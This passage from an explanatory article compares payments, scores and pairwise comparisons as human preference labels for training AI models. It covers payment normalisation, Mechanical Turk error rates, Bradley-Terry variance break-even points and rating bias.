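The annotators did not have to pay the amounts they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and hypothetical payments did not differ much. If people exaggerate every amount by the same factor, adjusting β corrects for it. A bias remains if they exaggerate more for some topics than others, for example because paying a lot for medical accuracy sounds responsible.

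Real payments are possible, at least for whole models. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked people to state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. It then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who had bid at least what it cost to provide paid that cost and received access, and everyone else paid nothing. The bid doesn't affect the price, so people risk missing a good deal if they bid too low and overpaying if they bid too high. Applying this to single responses would be harder, because annotators usually have no personal use for the answers they judge.

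Whitfill and Slocum also divide each annotator's payments by their standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the ranking of models unchanged. That holds for one person's rewards, but dividing different people's payments by different constants changes how much each person counts.

Suppose one annotator labels medical questions with payments that have a standard deviation of $10, and another labels questions about style with a standard deviation of $1. Dividing each payment by its annotator's standard deviation turns both a $20 medical correction and a $2 stylistic one into 2, which erases the difference that the payments were meant to record. Assigning comparisons to annotators at random would prevent this error, but the division would still assume that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. Dividing ratings by each person's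 slope has the same problem.

Experience with peer review is another reason for caution. A chair of a 2012 machine learning conference tried normalising reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful", as quoted in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018).

### When comparing beats scoring

Developers have usually preferred comparisons because people find them easier and more consistent. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They randomly assigned workers either to give a number for each item or to say which of two items had the higher number. They then converted the scores into comparisons and checked how often each method put two items in the wrong order. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give these figures for the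 five tasks with correct answers:

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |

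Comparing was faster and more accurate in every case. This result doesn't apply directly to payments, because Whitfill and Slocum's annotators saw both responses together, ranked them and then added an amount. Each label therefore includes an ordinary choice between the two responses, and the extra time was much smaller.

A noisier label can still contain more information. Shah and colleagues compare scores, which equal an item's quality plus normal noise, with choices between items, which depend on a noisy perception of the difference in quality. They prove that the best achievable error falls at the same rate for both as the number of judgements grows. Which method is better therefore depends on the amounts of noise and the range of qualities, not on the size of the dataset.

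The constants in the theorem are too loose to show which method is better in most cases. If qualities lie between −1 and 1 and the noise in comparisons has a standard deviation of 1, the theorem guarantees that comparisons are better only when the noise in scores exceeds about 100, and that scores are better only when their noise is below about 0.004.

For one comparison, large-sample formulas give a sharper answer. Suppose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that people prefer A with probability p = σ(Δ), and each payment equals Δ plus independent noise with standard deviation s. The variance of the estimated Δ is 1/(np(1 − p)) with n choices and s²/n with n payments. Payments are more precise if

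s < 1/√(p(1 − p)).

Take Δ = 2, where 88% of people choose A. With 100 choices, the typical error in Δ is 0.31. With 100 payments, it is 0.20 if s = 2 and 0.40 if s = 4, and the two methods are equally precise at s = 3.1. The break-even point rises quickly as preferences become clearer:

| Δ | Chance of choosing A | Payment noise at which both are equally precise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 |
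| 2 | 88% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 98% | 7.5 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 20.1 |

Payments are therefore most useful for clear improvements, where people nearly always make the same choice and their choices reveal little about the size of the improvement. On close calls, payments have to be almost as precise as the perceptions behind the choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, the noise in those perceptions has a standard deviation of 1.8. If a payment takes 10% longer to collect, each break-even point falls by about 5%.

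Shah and colleagues estimated the true numbers from five workers' answers. Comparisons gave a lower squared error than scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and pitch (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling, where the two methods had similar error rates, the squared errors were about the same (0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for scores). Comparisons gave a more accurate ranking on all three tasks.

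These calculations concern variance and assume that both kinds of label measure the same Δ, but scores can also be biased. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023), Ji, Wang and colleagues consider people whose ratings distort the true reward r but keep its order, such as an average rating of r² for rewards between 0 and 1. They prove a better guarantee for comparisons than for ratings when this distortion is extreme. The advantage disappears if people's comparisons are as biased and noisy as their ratings.

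The distortion matters even more for trade-offs between prompts. Raising the reward on one prompt from 0.2 to 0.5 is worth more than raising it on another from 0.8 to 1. But if the average rating for a reward of r is r², the first change raises the rating by 0.21 and the second by 0.36. A developer who trusted the ratings would choose the wrong improvement, even though the ratings rank the responses to each prompt correctly. Payments would cause the same error if people understated small differences and overstated large ones.

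Wang and Shah prove that scores can carry more information than their order alone, even when nobody knows how people use the scale. In their simplest case, two reviewers with unknown scales each score one of two items, assigned at random. A randomised rule is guaranteed to beat a coin flip at identifying the better item, though no deterministic rule is. The randomised rule picks the item with the higher score with a probability that increases with the gap g between the scores, such as ½ + ½g/(1 + g).

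Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, it scores 0.8 higher and the rule is right 72% of the time. If the strict reviewer gets the better item, the worse item scores 0.4 higher and the rule is right 36% of the time. The average is 54%. The scores contain some information beyond their order, but it can be very little when the reviewers' scales are unknown.

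Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers before choosing a method. Preferences have no known answers, but a developer could ask the same annotators to state payments again after a delay and estimate s from the variation in their answers. The estimate would be too low if they remembered their first answers. To check for bias, the developer could ask the annotators which of two improvements matters more and see whether their answers match the order of the payments.
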